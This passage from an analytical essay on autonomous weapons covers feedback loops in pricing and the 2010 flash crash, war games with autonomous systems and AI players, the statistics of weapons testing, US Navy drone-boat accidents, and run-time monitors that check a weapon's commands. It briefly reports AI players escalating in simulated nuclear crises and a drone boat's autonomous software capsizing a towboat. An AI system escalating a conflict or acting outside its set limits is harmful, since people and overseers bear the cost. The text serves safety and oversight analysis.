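Each seller's pricing rule made sense alone. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and charged more so that it could buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it. Against a fixed rival price of $50, profnath's program would have settled at about $49.90 and bordeebook's at about $63.50, and a tester would have approved both.

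The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price peaked on 18 April, when the seller profnath noticed it. Anyone who glanced at either seller's price could have seen that something was wrong, and there was plenty of time to look because the prices went through only one round of changes a day. The episode did little harm because nobody had to buy the book.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

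On 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped cause a brief collapse in American share prices. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

Markets were already nervous about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a large mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale by the same fund had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

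High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts but reduced their holdings by only about 2,000. Most of that volume came from contracts passing between traders, but the fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. At the program's rate of 9% of volume, 140,000 traded contracts called for the sale of about 12,600 more. The program sold faster, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.

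The high-frequency traders then passed 27,000 contracts back and forth in 14 seconds and ended up with only about 200 more. Few other buyers remained, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-Mini gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group's testimony that month. The pause broke the loop without anyone repairing the fund's program or switching it off. The program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose.

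Other pauses made matters worse because they stopped only some traders, whereas the five-second pause had stopped everyone trading the E-Mini at once. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual shares had their own automatic stops, which took effect at about the same time and left the remaining traders with almost nobody to trade with. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

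The official account of the cause is disputed. CME Group replied that the fund's sale was only 1.3% of the day's volume. Scharre recounts that in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and that a regulatory official called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance behind the crash. If so, the crash was partly caused by someone exploiting other people's predictable programs. Scharre concludes from the competing analyses that automated trading at least made the crash worse, which is all the comparison with weapons requires.

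### Who can halt an exchange of fire

After the crash, regulators introduced a five-minute halt in any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. For S&P 500 futures outside US trading hours, CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause after a move of 3.5% within an hour. These halts limit how far a loop can run, but they do not prevent sudden falls. Scharre reports that exchanges triggered more than 1,000 of them on one day in August 2015.

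Two opposing armies have no common authority that could pause both sides' weapons. A military can install safeguards on its own systems, as Scharre recommends, but it cannot pause the enemy's. Opponents could try to talk to each other, and some have set up hotlines for crises. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in flight because its satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. A hotline between the two governments already existed, but as Scharre points out, an American denial would have been weak evidence, since the United States would also have denied a real attack. Petrov had minutes to decide. If autonomous systems were responding to each other every second, people would not have time to place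 a call before the next response.

Since the growth depends on both multipliers, one side can sometimes stop it alone. If A stops responding and B only reacts to A, the exchange ends. But B may do more than react, and A's pause could then intensify the exchange. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack harder when an opponent shows restraint.

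Pausing an air-defence battery completely would let in drones already on their way. The state would do better to separate the responses that protect the base from those that mainly provoke the other side. The battery could keep intercepting drones, but a person would have to approve any increase in jamming or, if a linked weapon could carry them out, any strikes on launch sites.

Participants in a tabletop exercise by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, two American research institutes, considered how uncrewed aircraft and ships could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols on their own, even if China refused them or accepted them and then broke them. Acting alone is easier to defend for vehicles passing each other in peacetime than for weapons already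 exchanging fire, when restraint may lead to deaths within minutes.

### War games and experiments

The best-known attempt to play out such an encounter is a war game in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In the game's imagined conflict, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had large numbers of autonomous systems. RAND reported that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

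A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the course of the game. Early on, the American and Japanese side set the missile defences on its warships to full autonomy as a show of resolve, and China only watched. China's AI then recommended blockading a single Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, and the fleets withdrew.

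In this account, misunderstanding did at least as much damage as speed. The American side could not tell what the AI's blockade was for, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed vehicles carried little risk. RAND judged that escalation is less likely when people make most of the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. The United States and Japan operated roughly this way, but that left the initiative to China, whose machines made more of the decisions and whose people were more exposed.

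RAND called its report exploratory, and the foundation cautioned that the outcome of a war game depends on who plays it. The game also took place before today's AI models existed. One game can show how an escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

Newer war games have the same limit. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a player's account of a Hoover Institution war game, apparently from late 2025, in which an AI-enabled Chinese system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel. Because the malfunction was scripted, the game could show how people respond to such an accident, but it is not evidence that one would occur.

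The Davis Center's *Race Against AI* describes a simulation at Harvard in which participants faced a 50-second countdown to automated launches around the world. No one could recall the missiles after launch, and a single specialist had to cancel each system by hand. The simulation illustrates a practical weakness in relying on human supervision, since a person who has time to stop one weapon may not have time to stop twenty.

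Researchers have also begun to replace the human players in war games with AI. In September 2026, League and Dawson described in War on the Rocks a game in which AI players acted for two nuclear-armed states. They think it is still unknown why AI players escalate, and want researchers to calibrate the players and run carefully controlled games many times. Such work could eventually show how often different outcomes occur, as well as how they might come about. For now, it mostly concerns AI in the role of a national leader or adviser, which is very different from the software in an air-defence controller.

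In early 2023, the Washington institute CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is good evidence against the idea that leaders behave differently in a crisis merely because the other side has AI. But the players chose among policies such as diplomacy and economic pressure, so the result does not cover weapons that respond to each other within seconds.

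### The case for doubt

A sceptic can reasonably object that markets are a poor guide to war. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, while a battery has a limited number of interceptors and each takes time to reach its target. Traders also have to respond to one another's prices, whereas a weapon can have a fixed list of targets and ignore most of what the enemy does. The hypothetical battery has few ways to escalate, because it only shoots down what approaches it.

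No case of opposing weapons escalating against each other at machine speed appears to be publicly documented, which supports the sceptic. Laird's essay cites none, and argues from how the weapons would work and what opponents would fear. The nearest incident in Scharre's paper involved two weapons on the same side. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, another Patriot's radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar without killing anyone. The machine's action drew a much stronger response, but a person chose that response, and the exchange ended there.

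These objections justify doubt about sudden wars that machines start by themselves. They are much weaker against smaller loops, such as one in which decoys empty a battery's magazine, because those need only a few rounds of action and response and no unusual speed. The lack of documented cases also offers limited reassurance. Eisen could work out the booksellers' rules because both prices were public, and the regulators could reconstruct the crash because they had access to both sides' trades. After an exchange between two armies' weapons, each army has only its own half of the record, and usually keeps it secret. With only that half, an army may mistake a feedback loop for an enemy who kept attacking harder.

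## Testing before fielding, and stating what the results prove

Testers can hardly reproduce the battery's interactions with an enemy's adaptive software on a range. But most of the battery's other possible failures involve equipment that the ministry owns or can borrow, so testers can look for them before release. They cannot test every case, and they need to know how much they can claim from their results.

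### Counting the combinations

The invented battery has six component systems, each of which can be normal, degraded, on standby or offline. That makes 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations of states. Testing each combination in 12 environments, such as fog, heavy rain, jamming and large flocks of birds, would require 49,152 tests. At ten live trials a day, every day, running each test once would take more than 13 years, during which the radar's maker would release new software about 26 times.

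Two linked batteries have 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, joint states, not counting differences in weather. Testing them all at the same pace would take about 4,600 years.

Testers should be careful about excluding states that look pointless to test. A battery whose interceptor is offline, for example, cannot shoot anything down, but it can still send a wrong track to a neighbouring battery whose interceptors work.

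### Covering every pair

Testers can run far fewer trials if most failures need only two conditions at once. The six components form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of states, which makes 240 pairs of states to cover. Each test puts every component in some state, so it covers 15 of the 240. Covering them all takes at least 16 tests, and a well-chosen set has about 20. Adding the environment as a seventh factor raises the number of pairs to 528. Each of the 12 environments must then occur with each of a component's four states, so the minimum rises to 48 tests, which take about a week.

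Software can choose the tests by building a covering array, a table in which each row is a test and every combination of the chosen size appears at least once. This avoids more tests as the system grows. *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter, gives the example of 20 factors with five possible values each. Testing every combination would take about 95 trillion tests, but as few as 45 cover every pair of values.

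The evidence that small combinations of factors matter most comes largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which Rick Kuhn and colleagues examined software failures, including those behind 15 years of medical-device recalls. One or two factors triggered most failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six. In several studies, testing every combination of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing had found.

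Pairwise testing alone is much less dependable. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that it could identify 50% to 97% of software faults in various studies. At the low end, half the faults would remain in the weapon.

Testers can cover larger combinations, but the work grows quickly. The table counts only the battery's component states, not the environment. The third column is a lower limit, and real sets of tests are often somewhat larger.

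| Combinations covered | Number to cover | Fewest possible tests | Days at ten tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two components | 240 | 16 | 2 |
| Every three | 1,280 | 64 | 7 |
| Every four | 3,840 | 256 | 26 |
| Every five | 6,144 | 1,024 | 103 |
| All six | 4,096 | 4,096 | 410 |

Testing every combination of four components takes about a month, which is a reasonable time to spend on a weapon that will fire beside a town. By comparison, 20 tests chosen to cover pairs can include at most 400 of the 1,280 combinations of three, or fewer than a third. The 2003 loss of the F/A-18 may have been a failure that needed three conditions at once. On Hawley's account, it required a false missile track, a battery in automatic mode and an order that made a launcher ready, and any two of these alone would have been harmless.

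NIST's findings also may not carry over fully to weapons. Kuhn called the evidence from six early studies "certainly not conclusive", and in one of them the researchers had planted the errors themselves. The studies concern conventional software, whose rules were written by programmers, whereas the battery's classifier learned from examples. Whether it mistakes an aircraft for a drone may depend on dozens of slightly unusual measurements, so there is little reason to assume that such errors involve at most six factors.

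Covering arrays also miss any factor or state that nobody listed. Testing each combination once reliably finds only the faults that occur every time, so finding intermittent faults takes repeated trials. If a jammed radar makes the classifier misidentify one light aircraft in 50, a single test of that combination will miss the fault 98% of the time.

### What failure-free trials prove

Suppose the battery goes through 300 trials without launching at a crewed aircraft. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit on *p* at the value that gives a clean run only a 5% chance, which they find by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

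This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 300 trials and no failures, it is 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. They cannot say that it is zero, or even much lower than 1%. The bound can also sound more reassuring than it is. The battery makes 200 engagements a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean an average of two failures a year.

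| Claim | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day | Failures a year if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 1 month | 2 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months | 1 every 5 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | More than 8 years | 1 every 50 years |

A month of perfect results therefore does not rule out two launches a year at crewed aircraft. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a force of twelve such batteries would make a wrongful launch about every four years. No ministry will run the 30,000 live trials needed to establish that rate, so any such claim about a whole air-defence weapon rests mostly on something other than live tests.

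A test report should give the number of trials along with the error rate. The battery's legal reviewers relied on tests in which the classifier misclassified one track in 1,000, so they expected two errors a month. If the testers tried 1,000 tracks and saw one error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7 per 1,000 tracks, or between nine and ten errors a month. The ten a month that crews later recorded would not be very surprising. If they tried 10,000 tracks and saw ten errors, the bound is about 1.7 per 1,000, or between three and four a month. Ten a month would then be strong evidence that conditions in service differ from those in the tests.

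These figures all assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a range team flies 30 drones a day for ten days, using one route and one kind of weather each day. If the conditions that could cause a battery failure persist all day, the 300 trials amount to only ten separate pieces of evidence. Ten results without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%. Repeating a simulation can add even less evidence. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so running one scenario 30,000 times counts as a single trial.

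The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose the classifier's only weakness is that it mistakes one light aircraft in ten for a drone. If light aircraft made up 1% of the test tracks, its overall error rate was one in 1,000. Near the flying club they make up 5% of the tracks, so the same classifier makes five errors in 1,000, or ten a month. More tests with the original mix would have measured the one-in-1,000 rate more precisely, but would not have shown the ministry the higher rate near the club.

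Testers can reduce this problem by reporting a separate error rate for each kind of track. Anyone who knows the local traffic can then recalculate the overall rate. Testers should also decide in advance what counts as a failure and when they may discard a trial. If they stop whenever the weather turns bad, or throw out every run in which a sensor malfunctioned, their count of clean trials will come from easier conditions than the crew will face.

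### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest tests provide many trials but little realism, and the most realistic ones are too expensive to repeat often.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | How often one part errs on known inputs | Low: a classifier can sort 100,000 recorded tracks overnight | The recordings may be cleaner than what the part receives in use |
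| Simulation | How the modelled parts behave together in many conditions | High to build, low for each run | It omits whatever its builders left out |
| Live integration tests | Whether the real parts work together on a range | High: each trial needs crews, airspace, targets and often an interceptor | There are few trials, and only in conditions the range allows |
| Exercises against a thinking opponent | Whether capable people can find a way to defeat or confuse the weapon | Very high: two skilled teams for days or weeks | The opposing team is not the enemy, and safety rules restrict it |

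An opposing team that is allowed to change its tactics could discover in an afternoon that cheap decoys empty the battery's magazine. One success proves that the weakness exists, but a failure proves much less, because the team may have lacked time, imagination or the right drone. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to these attempts, because the team learns from each one. A failed attack is more reassuring if the team had advantages the enemy probably lacks, such as a copy of the classifier.

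Live tests depend on equipment that a military can lose. The US Navy uses an old, remotely operated ship to test the systems that defend its other ships against missiles. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Navy had no plan to replace what this ship provides. The Navy only partly agreed with GAO's recommendation to decide whether to keep that ability, but it fully accepted one to plan its investment in digital testing. Computers are cheaper to run than target ships, but the Navy still needs live results to check that its simulations are right.

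### Validating a simulation

Engineers verify a simulation by checking that the program does what its designers intended. They validate it by checking whether its results match the real world closely enough for a particular purpose.

For the battery, one purpose might be to predict where debris will fall. The engineers first decide how large an error they can accept, say 50 metres. They then fire 20 interceptors on the range and use the results of 12 firings to adjust the model. They use the adjusted model to predict the other eight results before looking at them, because a model can match the data its builders used to tune it and still fail on new data. They also compare the model's intermediate results with measurements, such as how often a jammed radar updates a track, because two errors can cancel out and produce a correct final answer.

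Even if all eight predictions are good, the model could still miss by more than 50 metres in almost a third of cases. The firings also provide little evidence of its accuracy in different conditions. A simulation that engineers validated in calm weather with one radar remains largely unvalidated for a storm with two radars. A ministry usually has the fewest live results for the rare and dangerous conditions it most wants to simulate.

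A simulation can still surprise its builders, for example by showing that two weapons with reasonable rules for responding to each other may escalate. But it can only work out the consequences of connections its builders put into it. If they assume that each radar receives only its own echoes, no number of runs will produce the ghost missiles in Postol's theory, which come from a second radar's pulses. More runs make the builders more certain of what the model does, but not of whether it is right.

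One partial remedy is to connect the real radar, controller and data link to a simulated sky. The machines then exchange their real messages, including any that nobody documented. This would probably expose a mismatch between the radar's update rate and the rate the classifier needs. It would still miss the second radar's pulses unless the simulation included them.

Clean simulated runs and clean live trials should therefore be counted separately. A useful report on the battery might state that in 300 live trials, with at most one component degraded and against two named types of drone, the battery never launched at a crewed aircraft. It would state how many days and crews the trials covered, and that the 95% upper bound on the rate of such launches is 1% if the trials were independent and typical. It would list the simulated results separately, with the conditions in which engineers had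 validated the model. Finally, it would show commanders the limits of the evidence by listing the conditions nobody had tested, such as two degraded components at once, or drones that change course when the battery fires.

### The US Navy's drone boats

Several US Navy tests of drone boats in 2025 went wrong where the boats, their control software and people had to work together. The boats were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme launched in 2023 to acquire thousands of air and sea drones. BlackSea Technologies and Saronic built the boats, and L3Harris and Anduril supplied software to control some of them. The boats did not yet carry live ammunition, but the Navy wanted a fleet that could eventually fight in swarms.

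In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and stopped. Crews worked through the night to tow them to shore. The Wall Street Journal's account, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, quotes a follow-up report in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril later responded to such reports by saying that it runs thousands of tests a year and that failures are part of how it develops products, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

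A more serious accident followed on 23 June, when a small boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat out of a Californian harbour. The drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. In a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" that had turned on the engine. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), reports that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the drone out of its autonomous mode. In that mode, the L3Harris software required the drone to stay 80 metres from every other object, but a rope still tied it to the towboat. The drone sped away, swerving from side to side. Another captain put a boat between the drone and the man in the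 water, and a third crew rescued him.

Keeping 80 metres from everything is a sensible rule for a boat on the open sea, and so is towing a boat out of harbour, but the two were dangerous together. Only two conditions were involved, "under tow" and "autonomous mode on", so pairwise testing would have covered the combination if somebody had listed "under tow" as a state. Testers could then have tried it with nobody aboard the towboat. A simulation of the boat's navigation would have missed the danger unless its builders had included the rope.

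In July, a boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it at speed and rode over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* used video to identify the stalled boat as a Saronic Corsair and the one that hit it as a BlackSea boat. The cause is less certain than in the June accident. Reporting for Reuters that August, Jeans quoted one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external control software. The Pentagon's innovation unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product and, according to Manson, that the operator who sent the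 June command was not its employee.

After the June accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Manson also reports that rival companies began sharing safety lessons. The button and display suit this fault because they act on the connection between the operator and the boat, but they will not prevent a different pair of conditions from causing another accident.

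In July 2026, the US military used three Corsairs to attack a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran. *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time* (CBS News, 2026) describes the attack as the US military's first use of sea drones in combat. The BlackSea boat took part in its first live-fire exercise that month, targeting a decommissioned American warship (Defense News, 2026). In September, the Navy ordered 30 larger uncrewed vessels, according to *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026).

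This is real progress in about a year, but weak evidence about reliability. Even if all three Corsairs worked perfectly, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The attack also provides little evidence about boats from different makers operating close together, which was the situation in the collision.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Someone outside a weapons programme should check how its testers counted the results, since the programme's managers want the weapon to pass. In the United States, this is the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose role under Directive 3000.09 is to judge the rigour of tests. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

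On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered immediate cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts on the grounds that redundant and non-essential functions slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), the order reduced the office from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer.

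A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. When the department halted a support contract, the office had trouble accessing test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

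The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes the fall to several factors. GAO's tables show that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth of 12 August 2026, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives the original figure as 126, but also gives 30 as the reduced figure.

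In their letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross add that Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. They believe the department has not done so. They also complain that by 31 July all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the dispute, including the Pentagon's answer that the cuts will save money.

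The warning about undocumented shortfalls comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size, and the armed services still run their tests. But an overworked reviewer is less likely to notice that 300 trials took place on only ten days, or that the test tracks included too few light aircraft. The risk is greatest for weapons on the Pentagon's faster acquisition route for prototypes and rapid fielding, where the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in February 2026. Its staff fear that the services could choose this route to avoid some tests.

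### Whether to ban unpredictable weapons

Even after all the tests, some of a weapon's behaviour will remain unknown. In 2021, the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", mainly because such weapons may strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its statement *Autonomous weapons* (18 November 2026) urges states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

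Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position, based on human control. Its March statement to the Geneva experts, *Box IV* (2026), calls adequate understanding of a weapon's effects a key component of meaningful human control. The coalition believes that many of the more complex systems could not be under such control, and it doubts that anyone can test them by simulation. It wants the draft's measures on testing and understanding to become binding law.

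Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reply that a ban would be hard to apply because predictability is a spectrum. No real weapon is likely to be completely predictable, and no military would sensibly deploy a completely unpredictable one. They also think unpredictability alone should not decide whether a weapon is banned. A weapon that behaves erratically but can do almost no harm might be acceptable. The danger from any weapon depends on its explosive payload, who is nearby and safeguards such as geofencing (which confines a weapon to a set area), remote deactivation and limits on how long it may operate.

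Their approach is closer to the ICRC's than it first seems. The word "sufficiently" in the ICRC's proposal implies that predictability comes in degrees, and Blanchard and colleagues accept that some systems may fall below the level that law and ethics require. They disagree more about how to set that level. The ICRC would write it into a prohibition, while Blanchard and colleagues would compare likelihood and severity and let a forum of many interested parties decide how much risk is tolerable. They admit that it is difficult to say who belongs in such a forum when the risk is international, though the people living under the battery's interceptors would presumably want to be included.

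Testing gives some support to the argument for limiting use, because a weapon with too many possible conditions to test thoroughly can be examined properly if limits rule most of them out. Suppose the ministry forbids automatic launches whenever more than one of the battery's components is in a state other than normal. Only 19 of the 4,096 combinations of component states remain, or 228 when each is paired with the 12 environments, and testers could try all of them in 23 days. One trial of each would not establish a failure rate, but the testers could repeat the important ones.

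Limits work less well against an opponent, who does not have to respect them. If attackers make their drones fly like light aircraft, the error rates from earlier trials no longer apply, and the ministry cannot tell from those trials how much danger the flying club would face if the battery fired at such tracks.

Supporters of a ban are right that some weapons should be prohibited as unpredictable, but that word is too vague to serve as a test, as their critics say. A better rule would prohibit use unless the state names the conditions of use, the highest rate of wrongful attacks it will accept in them, and the trials that support that figure. With all its components working, the battery might pass this test for automatic fire at fast drones. It would fail for automatic fire at slow tracks beside an airfield, so a person would have to approve each launch there.

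## Setting operating limits and monitoring the weapon in service

The rule that a person must approve every launch at a slow track is an operating limit. The battery needs other limits too, because its tests covered only some of the places, conditions and targets its crew may meet. Once the limits are in force, the ministry must also check whether the battery still behaves as it did in the tests.

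### Turning test results into limits

The UK Ministry of Defence's safety publication *JSP815 Element 7* (2026) says that engineers should propose an operating envelope, which is the range of conditions in which people may use the equipment, during the concept and design stages. Tests later show how much of that envelope the evidence supports.

The table gives possible limits on the invented battery's automatic fire. Outside them, the supervisor would have to approve each launch.

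| Limit on | What the evidence covers | Automatic fire allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Debris fell up to 900 metres from the interception | Only if the interception is at least 1,000 metres from the town |
| Duration | The longest continuous run lasted 12 hours | For 10 hours, then a restart and self-check |
| Target types | Trials against two types of fast drone | Against those types only |
| Component states | At most one component out of its normal state | Until a second component leaves its normal state |
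| Number of engagements | 300 clean trials | For five launches, then fresh approval |

The distance limit is a little longer than the measured value, and the time limit is a little shorter, because instruments have errors and crews may notice a change late. The limit on duration guards against faults that grow while a system runs, such as the timing error in the Patriot at Dhahran.

By the 3/*n* rule, a weapon that has had no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% over five launches and about 18% over 20. A pause after five launches reduces the danger only if the commander uses it to check something, such as what the last interceptors hit. In a mass attack, five launches might take less than a minute, so the commander may need to approve a larger number beforehand and accept the higher risk.

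The battery must also detect when it has reached a limit. For example, a ban on automatic fire in heavy rain requires a rain sensor, and the controller should block automatic fire if that sensor fails.

Operating limits matter more for AI than for most older equipment. Sari and Evans (2026) write in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that even advanced AI systems handle only fairly narrow tasks under specific conditions, and become prone to many kinds of error outside them. They argue that because these weaknesses are foreseeable, the people who operate such systems are legally obliged to address them.

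Crews can also go beyond a limit without meaning to. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes how the American system Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. A battery crew might similarly start using the battery's tracks to aim another weapon. The approval should therefore state what the battery is for, and somebody should check from time to time how the crew uses it.

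### Fielding in stages

The ministry can begin with tight limits and relax them as it gathers evidence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this task-based certification and compares it to the way people earn qualifications one by one during training. Testers certify a system for limited tasks and withhold certification for tasks in which it has not proved trustworthy.

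For the first six months, the battery might only recommend launches, and the supervisor would approve or refuse each one. The controller would record what it would have done without the supervisor. A recommendation to fire at a light aircraft would count as a failure even if the supervisor refused it. The ministry could then allow automatic fire at fast drones, first at one site and later at others.

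The battery should move up a stage when the evidence supports it rather than on a fixed schedule, because six months produces only about 100 engagements. Even if every recommendation in them was right, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Twelve batteries would produce about 1,200 engagements in that time, which would lower this upper limit to 0.25% if every recommendation was right and the engagements were independent. Attackers may also change tactics once they learn that the battery fires by itself.

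Staged fielding partly addresses the concern about delay that motivated the Pentagon's counter-drone memo. Troops get a useful weapon early, though it reacts more slowly until its performance justifies letting it fire without human approval.

### A simple program that watches a complex one

The software that chooses targets should not be the only software that enforces the limits. Engineers can put a small, separate program between the controller and the launcher, an approach known as run-time assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a monitor that checks whether each command from the main controller is safe. The monitor passes safe commands on unchanged, and a backup controller replaces or modifies unsafe ones.

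In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked regardless of why the pilot had stopped flying. A monitor on a complex controller is similarly independent of what it guards, so engineers can verify it without understanding the controller and need not repeat that work whenever the controller changes.

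The main controller can also be a machine, as in the Boeing 777, which according to *Certified Control* (2021) runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the simpler control laws of the 747. Britain's Military Aviation Authority also sees a need for protection in the design. Its *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) warns that AI may create safety risks that are hard to quantify, and that the regulator cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation".

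The battery's monitor could block an automatic launch if the track is slow, the object has sent a valid friendly reply, the data are more than two seconds old, or the crew has reached any limit in the table. These checks are short enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

Choosing what happens next is harder. An F-16 about to hit the ground can nearly always pull up, but a battery that holds fire may let a drone hit the base. The better fallback is to leave the decision to the supervisor, who then needs time and a display that explains the problem. The battery should stay in this mode until the supervisor restores automatic fire. Otherwise, a radar that flickered between normal and degraded would turn automatic fire on and off every few seconds.

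The monitor also has to act while the fallback can still work. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second, needs 40 metres to stop, so braking 10 metres from a wall is too late. If an interceptor reaches its target ten seconds after launch and needs three seconds to receive an order and destroy itself safely, the monitor has seven seconds after launch to catch a mistake.

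In one recent test of such a safeguard, the fallback was a greater weakness than detection. The *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most of the remaining failures came after the fallback had started, because it could not always recover in dense traffic. The ministry should therefore test the weapon's own fallback by measuring how well crews defend the base when they must approve every launch. An enemy who learns that jamming turns off automatic fire has a good reason to jam the battery just before an attack.

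A monitor can also make the same errors as the controller. If it had relied on the Patriot's interrogator in 2003, it would have received no friendly reply from the Tornado and would not have flagged the engagement. A monitor needs some independent information, such as civilian flight plans.

The problem grows when a weapon has many parts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) calls extending this design to such systems "non-trivial" and proposes a contract for each component, specifying what the component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. The map of the battery's connections already contains the assumptions, so engineers could turn it into contracts that software checks during operation. For example, the classifier's contract might require two radar updates a second. If jamming reduced the rate to one, the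 monitor would stop accepting the classifier's categories for automatic fire.

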